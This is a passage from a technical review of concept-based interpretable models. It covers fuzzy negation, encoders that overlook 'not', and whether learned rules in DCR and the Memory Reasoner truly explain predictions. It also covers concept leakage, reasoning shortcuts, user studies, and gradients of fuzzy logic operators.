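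A concept predictor with only one score per topic has a worse problem, since it has to place a text that doesn't mention the topic somewhere on the scale between bad and good. Using three scores avoids this, but the formula for the fuzzy "and" needs to be chosen carefully. Suppose the scores for service are 0.1 for "good", 0.2 for "bad" and 0.7 for "unknown". Then "not good" has degree 0.9 and "not bad" has degree 0.8. "Not good and not bad" leaves only "unknown", so it should have degree 0.7. Łukasiewicz's formula gives 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7, while the product gives 0.72 and the minimum gives 0.8.

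Rounding each score separately can also produce a contradiction. If "good", "bad" and "unknown" score 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, none reaches 0.5, so "not good", "not bad" and "not unknown" all become true, although one of the three states must apply. The Memory Reasoner's experiments use this rounding. Choosing the highest score would prevent the contradiction.

### How far "not" moves a rating

To score a phrase such as "not excellent", a concept predictor must account for how much "not" changes the rating. Researchers in sentiment analysis, which measures how positive or negative a text is, have long used two simple formulas. One reverses the rating around the neutral point. On a scale from 0 to 1 with 0.5 as neutral, it turns a rating x into 1 − x, the standard negation. The other shifts the rating by a fixed amount towards the opposite side.

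*Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis* (Taboada, Brooke and colleagues, 2011) describes a well-known system of the second kind, which uses dictionaries that give each word a polarity and a strength. The table compares the two formulas on made-up ratings.

| Phrase | Rating without "not" | Reversed | Shifted by 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not excellent | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| not good | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
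| not bad | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| not terrible | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

Reversal makes "not excellent" as harsh as "terrible", and "not terrible" as enthusiastic as "excellent". The shift is more plausible for both phrases, since "the service wasn't terrible" is still a mild complaint. The shift also ranks "not excellent" above "not good", which no fuzzy negation can do because it must reverse the order of the degrees.

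Standard negation, 1 − x, can be right inside a rule even where it is wrong for interpreting text. In a rule, the literal "not excellent" measures how far the food falls short of excellence. A concept predictor given the phrase "not excellent" has to estimate how good the food was. For a decent but ordinary meal, "not excellent" is almost completely true, and the rating may still be 0.6.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment*, compared the formulas with human ratings. They used a collection of film reviews in which people had rated every phrase on a 25-step scale. They took 2,261 cases of a phrase with a negator, such as "not", "never" or "didn't", and kept 416 for testing. Reversal and shifting predicted the rating of the whole phrase from the human rating of the phrase without its negator. The researchers fitted the size of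 the shifts to the training cases.

| Method | Average error on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| random guess | 0.280 |
| reversal | 0.148 |
| one fixed shift | 0.145 |
| separate shifts for each negator, and for positive and negative phrases | 0.139 |
| the same shifts, plus memorised phrases from the training data | 0.122 |
| neural network that processes the words | 0.110 |
| neural network that also receives the human rating | 0.106 |

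Reversal and a fixed shift performed almost equally well, and both halved the error of random guessing. Information about the words helped much more than the choice between the two formulas. The first neural network, which did not receive the human rating, did better than every formula. Adding the rating helped only with longer and more deeply nested phrases, where both networks made larger errors.

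Zhu and colleagues conclude that a system should model each negator separately. "Is never" changed ratings by 0.26 on average, which was significantly different from the effect of "do not". Four of the five most common negators also changed the ratings of positive and negative phrases by significantly different amounts.

Some qualifying words change ratings about as much as a negation does. Zhu and colleagues found three in a dictionary of 319 words that weaken a description: "barely", "unlikely" and "superficial". "Barely convincing" can therefore be much closer to "not convincing" than to "fairly convincing". Zadeh's squares and square roots can't reproduce this effect for a description that is fully true, because they leave a degree of 1 unchanged.

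### Text encoders that overlook "not"

Most concept predictors for text now start from a pretrained encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector. Sentences about similar things get similar vectors, often even when they contradict each other. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, trace this to how encoders learn a word's meaning from the words around it. "Good" and "bad" occur in much the same contexts, as do sentences with and without "not".

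In one example, which compares three sentences with "Global warming is real", the encoder MPNet gave the highest similarity to the sentence that contradicts that claim. The last column shows MPNet after further training on negated and uncertain sentences.

| What the sentence claims | Similarity in MPNet | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| global warming is made up | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| the evidence for it is too weak | 0.72 | 0.58 |
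| it is certainly happening | 0.78 | 0.85 |

MPNet was also tested on NevIR, in which each item has two contrasting search queries and two documents, one relevant to each query. A system passes an item only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries. Random ranking would pass 25% of the time, but MPNet passed only 8.1%. A score below chance would be expected from a system that largely ignores negation, because it tends to rank the documents in the same order for both queries and so gets one of them wrong.

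For the further training, Truong and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to rewrite each of about 31,000 sentences with four kinds of negation and two expressions of uncertainty. Examples of the four kinds are "the plane is not flying", "there is no plane flying", "the non-flying plane" and "the plane is grounded". The training moved each sentence's vector towards the uncertain versions and away from the negated ones. This raised the NevIR score to 40.6%, which is still far from reliable. It also reduced the average score on 56 general tests from 58.8 to 57.1, with a larger drop in ordinary document search, from 43.1 to 35.8.

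The uncertain versions matter for concept scores because a score can reflect either degree or probability. Linguists count both "probably" and "somewhat" as hedges, but "probably" qualifies how sure the writer is, while "somewhat" qualifies the noise itself. "It was probably very loud" and "it was definitely a bit loud" might both get 0.6 for "noisy", and a rule that receives only this number will treat them the same. Truong and colleagues' ablations don't establish how well their encoder handles uncertainty, because none of the tests they used in them measures it explicitly.

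Concept predictors should do better than these similarity tests suggest, because training on concept labels can teach them that "not good" usually means "bad". The Memory Reasoner's concept predictions on CEBaB were 92.7% accurate, but that average doesn't show how well it handles negation. If 5% of the labels depended on a negated phrase, a predictor could get all of those wrong and still be 95% accurate. Neither the Memory Reasoner paper nor Yang reports concept accuracy for negated phrases separately.

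### Negation in the name of a concept

The name of a concept may contain "not", which has no counterpart in a photograph. This matters when a system has no concept labels and instead measures how similar an image is to a phrase. CLIP, the best-known model for this purpose, turns images and captions into vectors and learns to make the vectors of matching pairs similar.

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) tested CLIP on multiple-choice questions about photographs. CLIP chose the right description 82% of the time when that description named something in the picture, and 3% of the time when it named something absent. Models of this type tended to choose sentences like "This image does not include a dog" for pictures that included a dog, as if the "not" were missing.

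Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is the training data: *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of the captions contain a negation, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) found that such captions often don't match their images. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that a lack of data can't fully explain the problem, because problems remained after other researchers trained models on captions with negations. It blames the way these models compare images with text.

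Measurements in *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) support the second explanation. Adding "not" to a concept's name changed the text vector by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. Ranking images by this change alone placed images without the concept above images with it 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the text vector does contain some information about the negation.

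The problem arises when the model calculates similarity. The vector for "not a dog" is the vector for "a dog" plus the change caused by "not", so its similarity to an image, before any rescaling, is the sum of one part from "a dog" and another from "not". The first part is high for pictures of dogs, and the second lowers the total a little. Unless the second outweighs the first, pictures of dogs will still match "not a dog" best. The negation signal was strongest for "not a", with an alignment score of 0.65, followed by "without a" at 0.59, "lacking a" at 0.55 and "no" at 0.53.

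Models that match text with sound have the same weakness. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) compared each negated query with its affirmative version in two such models, CLAP and WAVE-7B. The two versions ranked recordings similarly, with correlations of 0.76 for CLAP and 0.94 for WAVE-7B. A negated query acted like a weaker form of the affirmative one, so "no dog bark" worked more like "a faint dog bark". In WAVE-7B, moving the negation from one sound in a query to another also made little difference. This is the same confusion as between "severe but not constant" and "constant but not severe".

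Some researchers retrain CLIP on artificial captions with negations, but *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that some retrained models matched texts with unrelated images. The paper instead looks for a direction in CLIP's vectors that represents negation and uses it to steer the model. *Not Just What's There* adds separate components for negation and leaves CLIP unchanged.

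For images and sounds, rules over concepts offer a simpler solution. If the concept predictor gives "beard" a truth degree of x, the rule can compute "no beard" as 1 − x, so the encoder never has to process a negation. Converting the raw similarity into a sensible truth degree takes some labelled examples. Naming concepts without negation also makes rules easier to read. CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, has an attribute called "no beard", and some of the rules the Memory Reasoner learned for it contain the literal "not no beard".

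Text classifiers can't avoid negation in this way, because the writer of a review or medical note has already put the "not" in the input. A designer can ask a large language model to label the concepts, as Yang did for part of the restaurant data, but still needs to check the labels, especially on negated phrases.

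## Does the rule explain the prediction?

A rule and a prediction can be connected in three ways. In FLARE, the rules compute the label and are the same for every input. In Logic Explained Networks, a network computes the label and a formula approximates the network. FLUENT and CLMN also produce their final label outside the rule. In DCR and the Memory Reasoner, a neural network generates or selects a rule for each input, and that rule then computes the label.

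Fidelity, the measure used for imitations, can't show whether the rule explains the prediction in DCR or the Memory Reasoner, because evaluating the chosen rule always reproduces the model's output. The network may have chosen the rule because of the concepts, or because the rule yields a label that the network had already computed by other means.

Debot and Marra distinguish two properties that are often both called "interpretable". A model is functionally interpretable if people can follow the calculation that produces the label, and representation-interpretable if every input to that calculation has a meaning people know. Their example is a linear layer that receives the concepts plus one unnamed number. If that number encodes the label, people can follow the calculation but learn nothing from it.

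### Any label from DCR's formulas

In DCR, each concept contributes max(1 − relevance, literal), and a label's score is the smallest contribution. If every relevance is 0, every contribution is 1, so the score is 1 whatever the concepts are. If the rule generator gives full relevance and the wrong role to a concept that is completely true or false, that concept's literal is 0, so the score is 0. The rule generator can therefore produce either answer without any change in the concept scores. It only needs information about the label, which concept embeddings can carry.

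DCR measures each concept's relevance against the average, so it can hardly set every relevance to 0, but the roles alone are enough. The table shows the earlier lemon (0.8 for "round" and 0.9 for "yellow") under the four rules DCR could write for "banana" when both concepts are fully relevant.

| Rule for "banana" | First literal | Second literal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| round and yellow | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
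| not round and yellow | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| round and not yellow | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| not round and not yellow | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Only the rule that describes the lemon gives a high score. When all relevances are 1, DCR can accept any label for any input only with a rule that lists the input's own concepts. The rule for "banana" would be the same as the rule for "lemon", so it can't explain why the model preferred one to the other. Barbiero and colleagues report a temperature with this effect for their three synthetic datasets, and they credit DCR with finding the true rules in two of these experiments, exclusive or and Trigonometry.

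Exclusive or also shows that DCR's embeddings must contain information about more than their own concepts. For the label "true", the role network has to produce "A" and "not B" when only A holds, and "not A" and "B" when only B holds. If each embedding contained information about its own concept alone, the role network would produce "A" and "B" when both hold, and the label "true" would get a high score although the right answer is "false". DCR classifies this case correctly, so at least one embedding must contain information about the other concept or about the label. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) calls information about other concepts interconcept leakage and finds it in Concept Embedding Models, the usual source of DCR's embeddings.

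The rule "A and not B" is still a correct account of exclusive or, which we can confirm because we know the answer in advance. Where nobody knows the right rules, a reader can't tell whether a rule gives the reason for a label or the networks fitted the rule to the label. DCR's good stability scores don't show which it is, since a list of an input's concepts also stays the same when the input changes slightly.

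### Three rules for every decision

The Memory Reasoner can't invent a rule for a new input, but *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* proves that three stored rules are enough to give any answer:

- a rule with no conditions, which is always true
- a rule that requires every concept
- a rule that excludes every concept

To accept a label, the selector picks the rule with no conditions, which is always true. To reject it, the selector picks a rule that is false for that input. If any concept is missing, this can be the rule that requires every concept, and if none is missing, it can be the rule that excludes every concept. Since the selector receives the whole input, the model can match any ordinary network's decisions with any set of concepts. The paper presents this as a strength, because accuracy no longer depends on having good concepts, but acknowledges that with these three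 rules the selector would merely act as a proxy for the label.

The paper's reply is a training term that favours typical rules, an idea it takes from psychological research on how people form categories. This partly answers the objection, but the term penalises a rule with no conditions less when there are fewer concepts. Each concept that a rule leaves open halves its score, so with twelve concepts a rule with no conditions scores about 1/4,000, whereas a rule that matches all twelve scores 1. With a single concept, a rule with no conditions still scores 0.5, which may be why the model learned one when "five o'clock shadow" was the only concept available.

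The term doesn't protect rejections, because any false rule is enough to reject an input. If one stored rule contains "round" and another contains "not round", then for every possible input at least one of them is false, and the selector can reject any input by choosing that rule. The rule behind a "yes" therefore deserves more trust than the rule behind a "no".

### How much gets past the concepts

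One experiment in the same paper shows the extra information. The researchers removed the concepts for 0 and 1 from the task of adding two handwritten digits. Images of 0 and 1 then have the same concept scores, because neither shows any of the remaining digits. About 36% of pairs contain at least one such image, and the best possible guess from the concepts is right for half of those pairs. A fixed rule could therefore get at most about 82% of the sums right, even with perfect concept scores.

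| Second stage | Accuracy without the concepts for 0 and 1 |
|---|---|
| Neural network on concept scores | 72.5% |
| Decision tree on concept scores | 77.6% |
| DCR | 92.2% |
| Concept embeddings | 92.9% |
| Memory Reasoner | 94.7% |

In every model that exceeds 82%, information can reach the prediction without passing through the concepts. For a 3 followed by a 1, the Memory Reasoner might justify the sum 4 with a rule that requires a 3 in the first image and none of the listed digits in the second. That rule also holds for a 3 followed by a 0, whose sum is 3. The selector's choice separates the two sums, and that choice isn't part of the rule.

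Debot and Marra propose a general measure of this dependence, the Sidechannel Independence Score. They replace the sidechannel's value with one that doesn't depend on the input, such as an average over the training examples. The score is the share of predictions that stay the same. In DCR the sidechannel is the rule itself, and in the Memory Reasoner it is the choice of rule. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, in some cases even when the concepts were sufficient and the second stage didn't need the sidechannel.

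In a linear model of celebrity photographs, adding a penalty for such dependence lowered the best accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%, and the largest weights moved from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair. On digit addition, the loss of accuracy was severe. DCR could be either accurate but entirely dependent on its sidechannel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. The Memory Reasoner had the same problem until Debot and Marra changed how it learns its rules, after which it was nearly perfect in both accuracy and independence.

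*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler remedy, randomly switching off parts of the sidechannel during training. The more often this happens, the more the predictions depend on concepts. In Debot and Marra's comparison, this helped less than their penalty.

The independence score is a harsh test for DCR. Without its sidechannel, DCR is no more expressive than a linear layer, so it must fail on exclusive or, even though all four rules it produced for that task were correct. A low score shows that the choice of rule carries information, but not that the rule is wrong.

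### Leakage through the scores themselves

A model without a sidechannel can still leak, because a soft score can carry information beyond whether its concept is present. Suppose a concept predictor gives bananas 0.95 for "yellow" and lemons 0.85. Both fruits are yellow, so both scores are right. But a second stage that adds 20 · (yellow − 0.9) points to "banana" gives bananas 1 point and takes 1 point from lemons. It separates the two fruits perfectly using a property they share, and the explanation would be "banana because yellow". Joint training encourages this, since scoring lemons slightly lower barely reduces concept accuracy but makes the label much easier to predict.

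DCR's minimum has no weights that could magnify a difference of 0.1, but that difference can still decide the outcome if two labels have nearly equal scores.

Rounding at 0.5 turns both scores into "true", which removes the difference between them. Each concept then carries only a yes or a no, but many concepts together can still carry a lot of information. Eight concepts have 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code. Rounding also doesn't restrict embeddings or selectors. All the models in the digit table used rounded concept scores, and three of them still exceeded the 82% limit.

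Reviews of this research disagree on whether rounded or soft concepts leak more. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, cite a 2021 paper as finding that rounded concepts leak more. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, cite the same paper as finding the opposite. The fruit example and Saralajew and colleagues' own measurements favour the second reading.

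*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, so some leakage is necessary for accuracy and for useful corrections by experts. It also argues that the evidence that leakage harms interpretability is often inconclusive. The digit experiment supports the point about accuracy, since someone who needs correct sums is better off with 95% than with 82%. But the rule then only partly explains the answer, and users should be told so. Saralajew and colleagues similarly argue that extra accuracy is not a defect, but that researchers should find out where it comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

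### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Their audit, from October 2026, does this for CUB, the collection of bird photographs that most concept models use as a benchmark. They first tested how well the concepts alone could identify the birds. Classifiers that received the human annotations of each photograph, but not the image, identified at most 37.5% of the birds, while published concept models often exceed 70%. The gap is large, although 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit. A single person annotated each photograph, and yes-or-no answers omit differences of degree that a network can detect.

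Next, they tried to predict the species from trained models' concept scores alone, using a simple linear classifier. They tested a Concept Embedding Model and an ordinary concept bottleneck, each with one version trained on separate annotations for every photograph and another trained on the majority vote for each species. The figures are percentages of birds identified correctly.

| Model | Annotations | Model's own prediction | From scores | From rounded scores | From embeddings |
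|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embeddings | per photograph | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 |
| Concept bottleneck | per photograph | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – |
| Concept embeddings | per species | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | per species | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – |

In the first row, the linear classifier is 15 points less accurate on the scores than on the embeddings. Rounding the scores lowers accuracy by another 13 points, to about the level achieved with the human annotations. A non-linear classifier might do somewhat better on the scores, but the linear one did well enough on the embeddings to suggest that linearity isn't the main limitation.

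Rounding hardly matters with species-level annotations, because a network that recognises the species can output that species' list of concepts. These annotations agree with those of individual photographs only about 82% of the time, yet both models predicted about 95% of the species-level labels correctly. The models must therefore have predicted many concepts that the photographs don't show.

To find out where the information enters, Saralajew and colleagues restricted the concept predictor to small patches of the image.

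| What the concept predictor can use | Species identified from its scores | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| whole image | 72% | 95.8% |
| patches of 33 × 33 pixels | 43% | 90.4% |
| patches of 17 × 17 pixels | 32% | 84.0% |
| patches of 9 × 9 pixels | 16% | 76.2% |

Most of the species information therefore comes from outside the patch that shows the concept, although the smallest patches also make the concepts hard to recognise. Training the 33-pixel version on species labels as well raised its species accuracy from 43% to 55% but cut its concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. This is how leakage arises, as the scores come to encode the species at the expense of the concepts.

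The last test blurred the body part that a concept refers to, such as the wing for a concept about wing colour. In the Concept Embedding Model, this lowered the concept's score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random part did. Yet it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the model was using the part to predict the species but made little use of it to score the concept.

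The 33-pixel version responded much more, with an average drop of 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1. The drop was 0.755 for parts of the head but 0.135 for other parts. When trained on species-level labels, this model often based its scores for body, wing and tail concepts on the head, which is the easiest part to tell species apart by. It did this much less when trained on annotations of individual photographs.

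Neither of the audited designs uses logical rules, but a rule would have the same problem. "Brown wing and not striped breast" might compute the label exactly as written while both truth degrees are based on the bird's head. Nobody could discover this by studying the rule. An expert who corrects the "brown wing" score after looking at the wing would also get unpredictable results, because the second stage has learned to treat that score as evidence about the species.

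### Wrong concepts and wrong rules that give right labels

The bird models learned from concept labels. A model trained without them can learn the wrong meaning for a concept and still predict every final label correctly. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) analyses the problem for systems that receive their rules from people.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the car learns only from correct decisions to stop or go, its network may report a red light whenever a pedestrian appears. The car still stops when it should, but the explanation is wrong. This becomes dangerous if the rules change so that, in an emergency, the car may proceed unless there are pedestrians. It would then drive on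 when a pedestrian appears, because its network reports only a red light. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would also be worthless, because the network can mistake a pedestrian for a red light.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces reasoning shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. The rule "pedestrian or red light" gives the same result when the two concepts are swapped, so a model could confuse them and still make every decision correctly.

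When the model also learns its rules, it can go wrong in many more ways, some of them harmless. For example, a network might learn "round" in reverse, giving high scores to fruits that aren't round, and then use "round" in its banana rule where it should have used "not round". The predicted labels are still right, and renaming the concept fixes the problem. Until then, a reader can't tell what a "not" in the learned rule means.

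Other combinations can't be repaired by renaming. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) consider a model that must decide whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The model can solve this task by reading every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, so it treats a 3 and a 7 as the same digit. For a version with only small digits, they count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model learns it.

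They then trained several models without digit labels. One, Deep Symbolic Learning, learns a truth table and evaluates it with fuzzy logic. They gave DeepProbLog the correct rules, while the concept bottleneck learned its second stage. The scores are F1, with a maximum of 1.

| Model | Task | Labels | Digits | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | sum | 0.98 | 0.99 | – |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | sum | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
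| Concept bottleneck | sum | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| DeepProbLog | odd or even | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | odd or even | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Concept bottleneck | odd or even | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |

On the odd-or-even task, the fuzzy rule learner gets nearly all the labels right, even though it misidentifies almost all the digits and its rules are no better than chance. On sums, it gets the labels, digits and rules right. Addition has no shortcuts if the model processes each image separately. For example, a pair of 7s has the sum 14, so a network that treats both images alike can only interpret them as 7s. DCR's success with unlabelled digits was on addition, which is about the most favourable task one could pick, so it provides little evidence about tasks whose labels don't determine the concepts. CLMN's rule, which was most accurate when its concepts were mostly wrong,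 is closer to the odd-or-even case.

Bortolotti and colleagues also tested whether extra supervision helps. They trained a concept bottleneck on the odd-or-even task without any pairs in which an even digit comes before an odd one. A model can label the remaining pairs correctly by subtracting the second digit's parity from the first's, but for the missing pairs this gives −1, which isn't a label.

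| Training with digit labels | Second stage also trained on true digits | Familiar pairs | Missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| no | yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| yes | no | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| yes | yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With concept labels alone, the model could still learn a wrong rule from correct digits. This matters for DCR, FLARE and the Memory Reasoner, which normally train with concept labels. If two concepts nearly always occur together in the data, a learned rule may use either one, and you can't tell from the test accuracy which one belongs there.

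Contrastive learning, one of the less demanding remedies, trains a network to give altered copies of an image similar representations. It kept different digits from merging but did not make the concepts or rules correct. Other common methods brought no benefit on this task. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) proposes using a single labelled image per digit as an anchor. Marconato and colleagues also describe a method that exposes shortcuts without removing them. It trains five to ten concept predictors to get all the labels right while differing from one another as much as possible. Where the predictors disagree about a concept, the labels have not determined its meaning, and users should distrust any rule that contains it.

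### Do concept explanations improve decisions?

A rule might help people even if it doesn't fully explain the model, so the practical test is whether people decide better with it. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran the largest experiment of this kind. They asked 363 people to tell fraudulent emails from legitimate ones and 342 people to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model classified correctly. The model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

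| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76% | 73% |
| predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| label and concepts that the user can change | 83% | 83% |

People who saw the concepts along with the predicted label did slightly better than the model's 80% and clearly better than people without help. Most of the gain came from the label, though, and neither task showed a significant overall difference between seeing the label alone and seeing the concepts too. The concepts did help when the model was wrong about an email, where 68% of answers were correct with the concepts and 55% with only the label.

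People made sensible use of the option to change concepts. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and only 5% of the correct ones. About a third of the participants who had the option never used it. Excluding them raises accuracy on sparrows to 86%, a barely significant improvement over the label alone (p = 0.049), but the people who chose to interact may have been more careful. Excluding them made no difference for emails. In both tasks, those who interacted rated the model lower on one question, whether it could outperform a novice, perhaps because they had noticed its mistakes.

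Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise and people engage with them. For the sparrow task, they chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the annotations by hand, so the 83% is a best case, given what the audit found about ordinary bird photographs. They also excluded 38% of the people recruited for that task, mostly for inattention or for leaving the browser tab. Participants saw a list of detected concepts, not a logical rule, so the experiment can't show whether "and" and "not" make an explanation more useful.

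Earlier studies were much smaller. Bogani and colleagues describe a 2023 study, with 15 people per group, in which concept explanations improved play in two games, and a 2025 blackjack study with 13 per group. In the blackjack study, being able to change concepts seemed to help when the model was often wrong. But players had to use a continuous slider to set yes-or-no facts, such as whether the dealer's card was worth ten. Bogani and colleagues suspect that the values in between, which are also routine in soft rules, confused them.

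Asking people which explanation they prefer is easier than measuring their decisions, but it measures something different. In *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026), three people judged each comparison between the concepts that two models gave for the same photograph, choosing the more useful explanation. All three agreed on only 31.4% of the 900 comparisons, and 12.1% had no majority. Such judgements also can't detect leakage. Someone who sees a brown-winged bird next to the words "brown wing" will probably approve, even if the score came from the bird's head.

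## What soft truth values do for training, and what rounding them changes

Soft truth values make "not" and "very" harder to interpret and help information leak past the concepts. Designers use them anyway, mainly because ordinary gradient descent can't train a crisp rule.

### A crisp rule has no slope

Gradient descent improves a model in small steps. For each adjustable number, it calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the error would change if that number rose slightly. Suppose a concept predictor gives a banana 0.3 for "yellow", and the rule "banana if yellow and not round" uses scores rounded at 0.5. Raising the score to 0.31 leaves "yellow" false and the prediction wrong, so the gradient is zero. The same is true at every other score except 0.5, where the output jumps and the gradient is undefined. Choosing which concepts to include in a rule presents the same problem,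 because a rule either contains "yellow" or doesn't.

A soft rule has a gradient, but the t-norm determines which concepts receive it. The table shows this for a rule that joins ten concepts, each true to degree 0.85. A gradient of 0.23 means raising one concept's score by 0.01 raises the rule's degree of truth by 0.0023.

| "And" | Degree of the rule | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.85 | 1 for one concept, 0 for the other nine |
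| Product | 0.20 | 0.23 for each concept |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 for every concept |
| Yager, p = 2 | 0.53 | 0.32 for each concept |

Suppose a rule joins ten concepts with "and", and each scores about 0.85. The minimum gives the whole gradient to the lowest score, even if the other nine are only slightly higher. The product spreads the gradient almost evenly across all ten. Łukasiewicz's formula adds up how far each score falls short of 1, and the rule scores 0 if the total is 1 or more. Here the total is about 1.5, so a small improvement in any concept leaves the rule at 0. The ten scores would have to average more than 0.9 before the rule gave any gradient to train on.

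The last row comes from a family of t-norms named after Ronald Yager. The formula raises each shortfall from 1 to the power p, adds the results, takes the p-th root and subtracts it from 1, replacing any negative result with 0. At p = 1 this is Łukasiewicz's formula, and as p grows it approaches the minimum.

The product's own weakness is that the gradient for each concept is the product of all the other concepts' scores, so it is smallest when the rule is most clearly false. If all ten concepts are at 0.5, as they might be early in training, each gets a gradient of only 0.002. The usual remedy is to train on the logarithm of the product, which is a sum of logarithms. The gradient for each concept is then 1 divided by its own score, here 2, whatever the other scores are. This works only if the conjunction is the last step, with no "or" or "if" applied to its result.

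### Operators that pass too little

van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, examined a large collection of fuzzy operators for such defects. They studied a related task, in which people write the rules and the rules' truth degrees help to train a network on unlabelled images. The slopes of the operators are the same in both tasks, so much of the analysis also applies to learned rules.

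The first concern is how often the gradient is zero. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Łukasiewicz's "and" has a nonzero gradient in only 1/n! of cases, where n is the number of inputs. That is half of cases for two inputs and one in 3.6 million for ten. Yager's t-norm with p = 2 has a nonzero gradient in 79% of cases for two inputs, but in only about one in 400 for ten. Real concept scores are not spread evenly, so these fractions indicate a risk but don't predict how often the gradient will be zero in practice.

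The second concern is that some operators send the gradient to only one input. Minimum and maximum do this, as does any formula that combines them. DCR's formulas use only minimum, maximum and 1 − x, so a label's score always equals one of the numbers that went into it, or 1 minus that number. In the earlier table for a soft, fairly yellow fruit, the banana score of 0.7 was the truth degree of "yellow". The role of "yellow" was 0.9, further from 0.5 than the truth degree, so it had no influence on the result. When DCR trains on fixed concept scores, as in most of Barbiero and colleagues' experiments, this fruit would give the role and relevance networks no signal for the label "banana".

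How a rule is written can also affect whether training succeeds. "(a and b) or (c and not a)" means "if a then b, otherwise c". With minimum and maximum, gradient descent made this formula true from all starting values, while with Łukasiewicz's operators it succeeded from about 83.5% of random starts. "(a or b) and (not a or c)" expresses the same kind of choice with b and c swapped, but with minimum and maximum, training succeeded from only 88.8% of starts. For example, starting from a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, training raises a past 0.5, then lowers it again, and keeps repeating this cycle. The first formula is in disjunctive normal form, which concept models often use anyway and which seems safer in this case.

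### Black ravens

The "if" in a rule causes a less obvious problem, which *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) illustrates with the rule "if something is a raven, it is black". When a network classifies something as a raven but not as black, training can restore consistency by raising the truth value of "black" or lowering that of "raven". Lowering "raven" is usually right, because there are far more non-black things that aren't ravens than there are ravens.

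Some fuzzy versions of "if" do the opposite. In the next table, the network gives an object 0.1 for "raven" and 0 for "black", so the object is almost certainly neither. The last column gives the accuracy in one of the digit experiments described below, where a network trained without rules reached 95.2%.

| "If a then c" | Formula | Gradient for "raven" | Gradient for "black" | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
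| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 0 | +1 | 90.5% |
| Goguen | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | 0 | +10 | 93.6% |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, 1 − a + c) | −1 | +1 | 96.0% |
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ac | −1 | +0.1 | 96.3% |
| Kleene-Dienes | max(1 − a, c) | −1 | 0 | 95.7% |

Gödel's "if" never lowers the truth value of "raven". In the digit experiment, it raised the right statements only 5% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. With Reichenbach's version, 91% of the gradient lowered conditions, and 98% of that was correct. The 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because most statements of the form "this image shows a 7" are false, so lowering them at random would also be right most of the time. The other 9% raised conclusions and was correct 73% of the time, far above chance.

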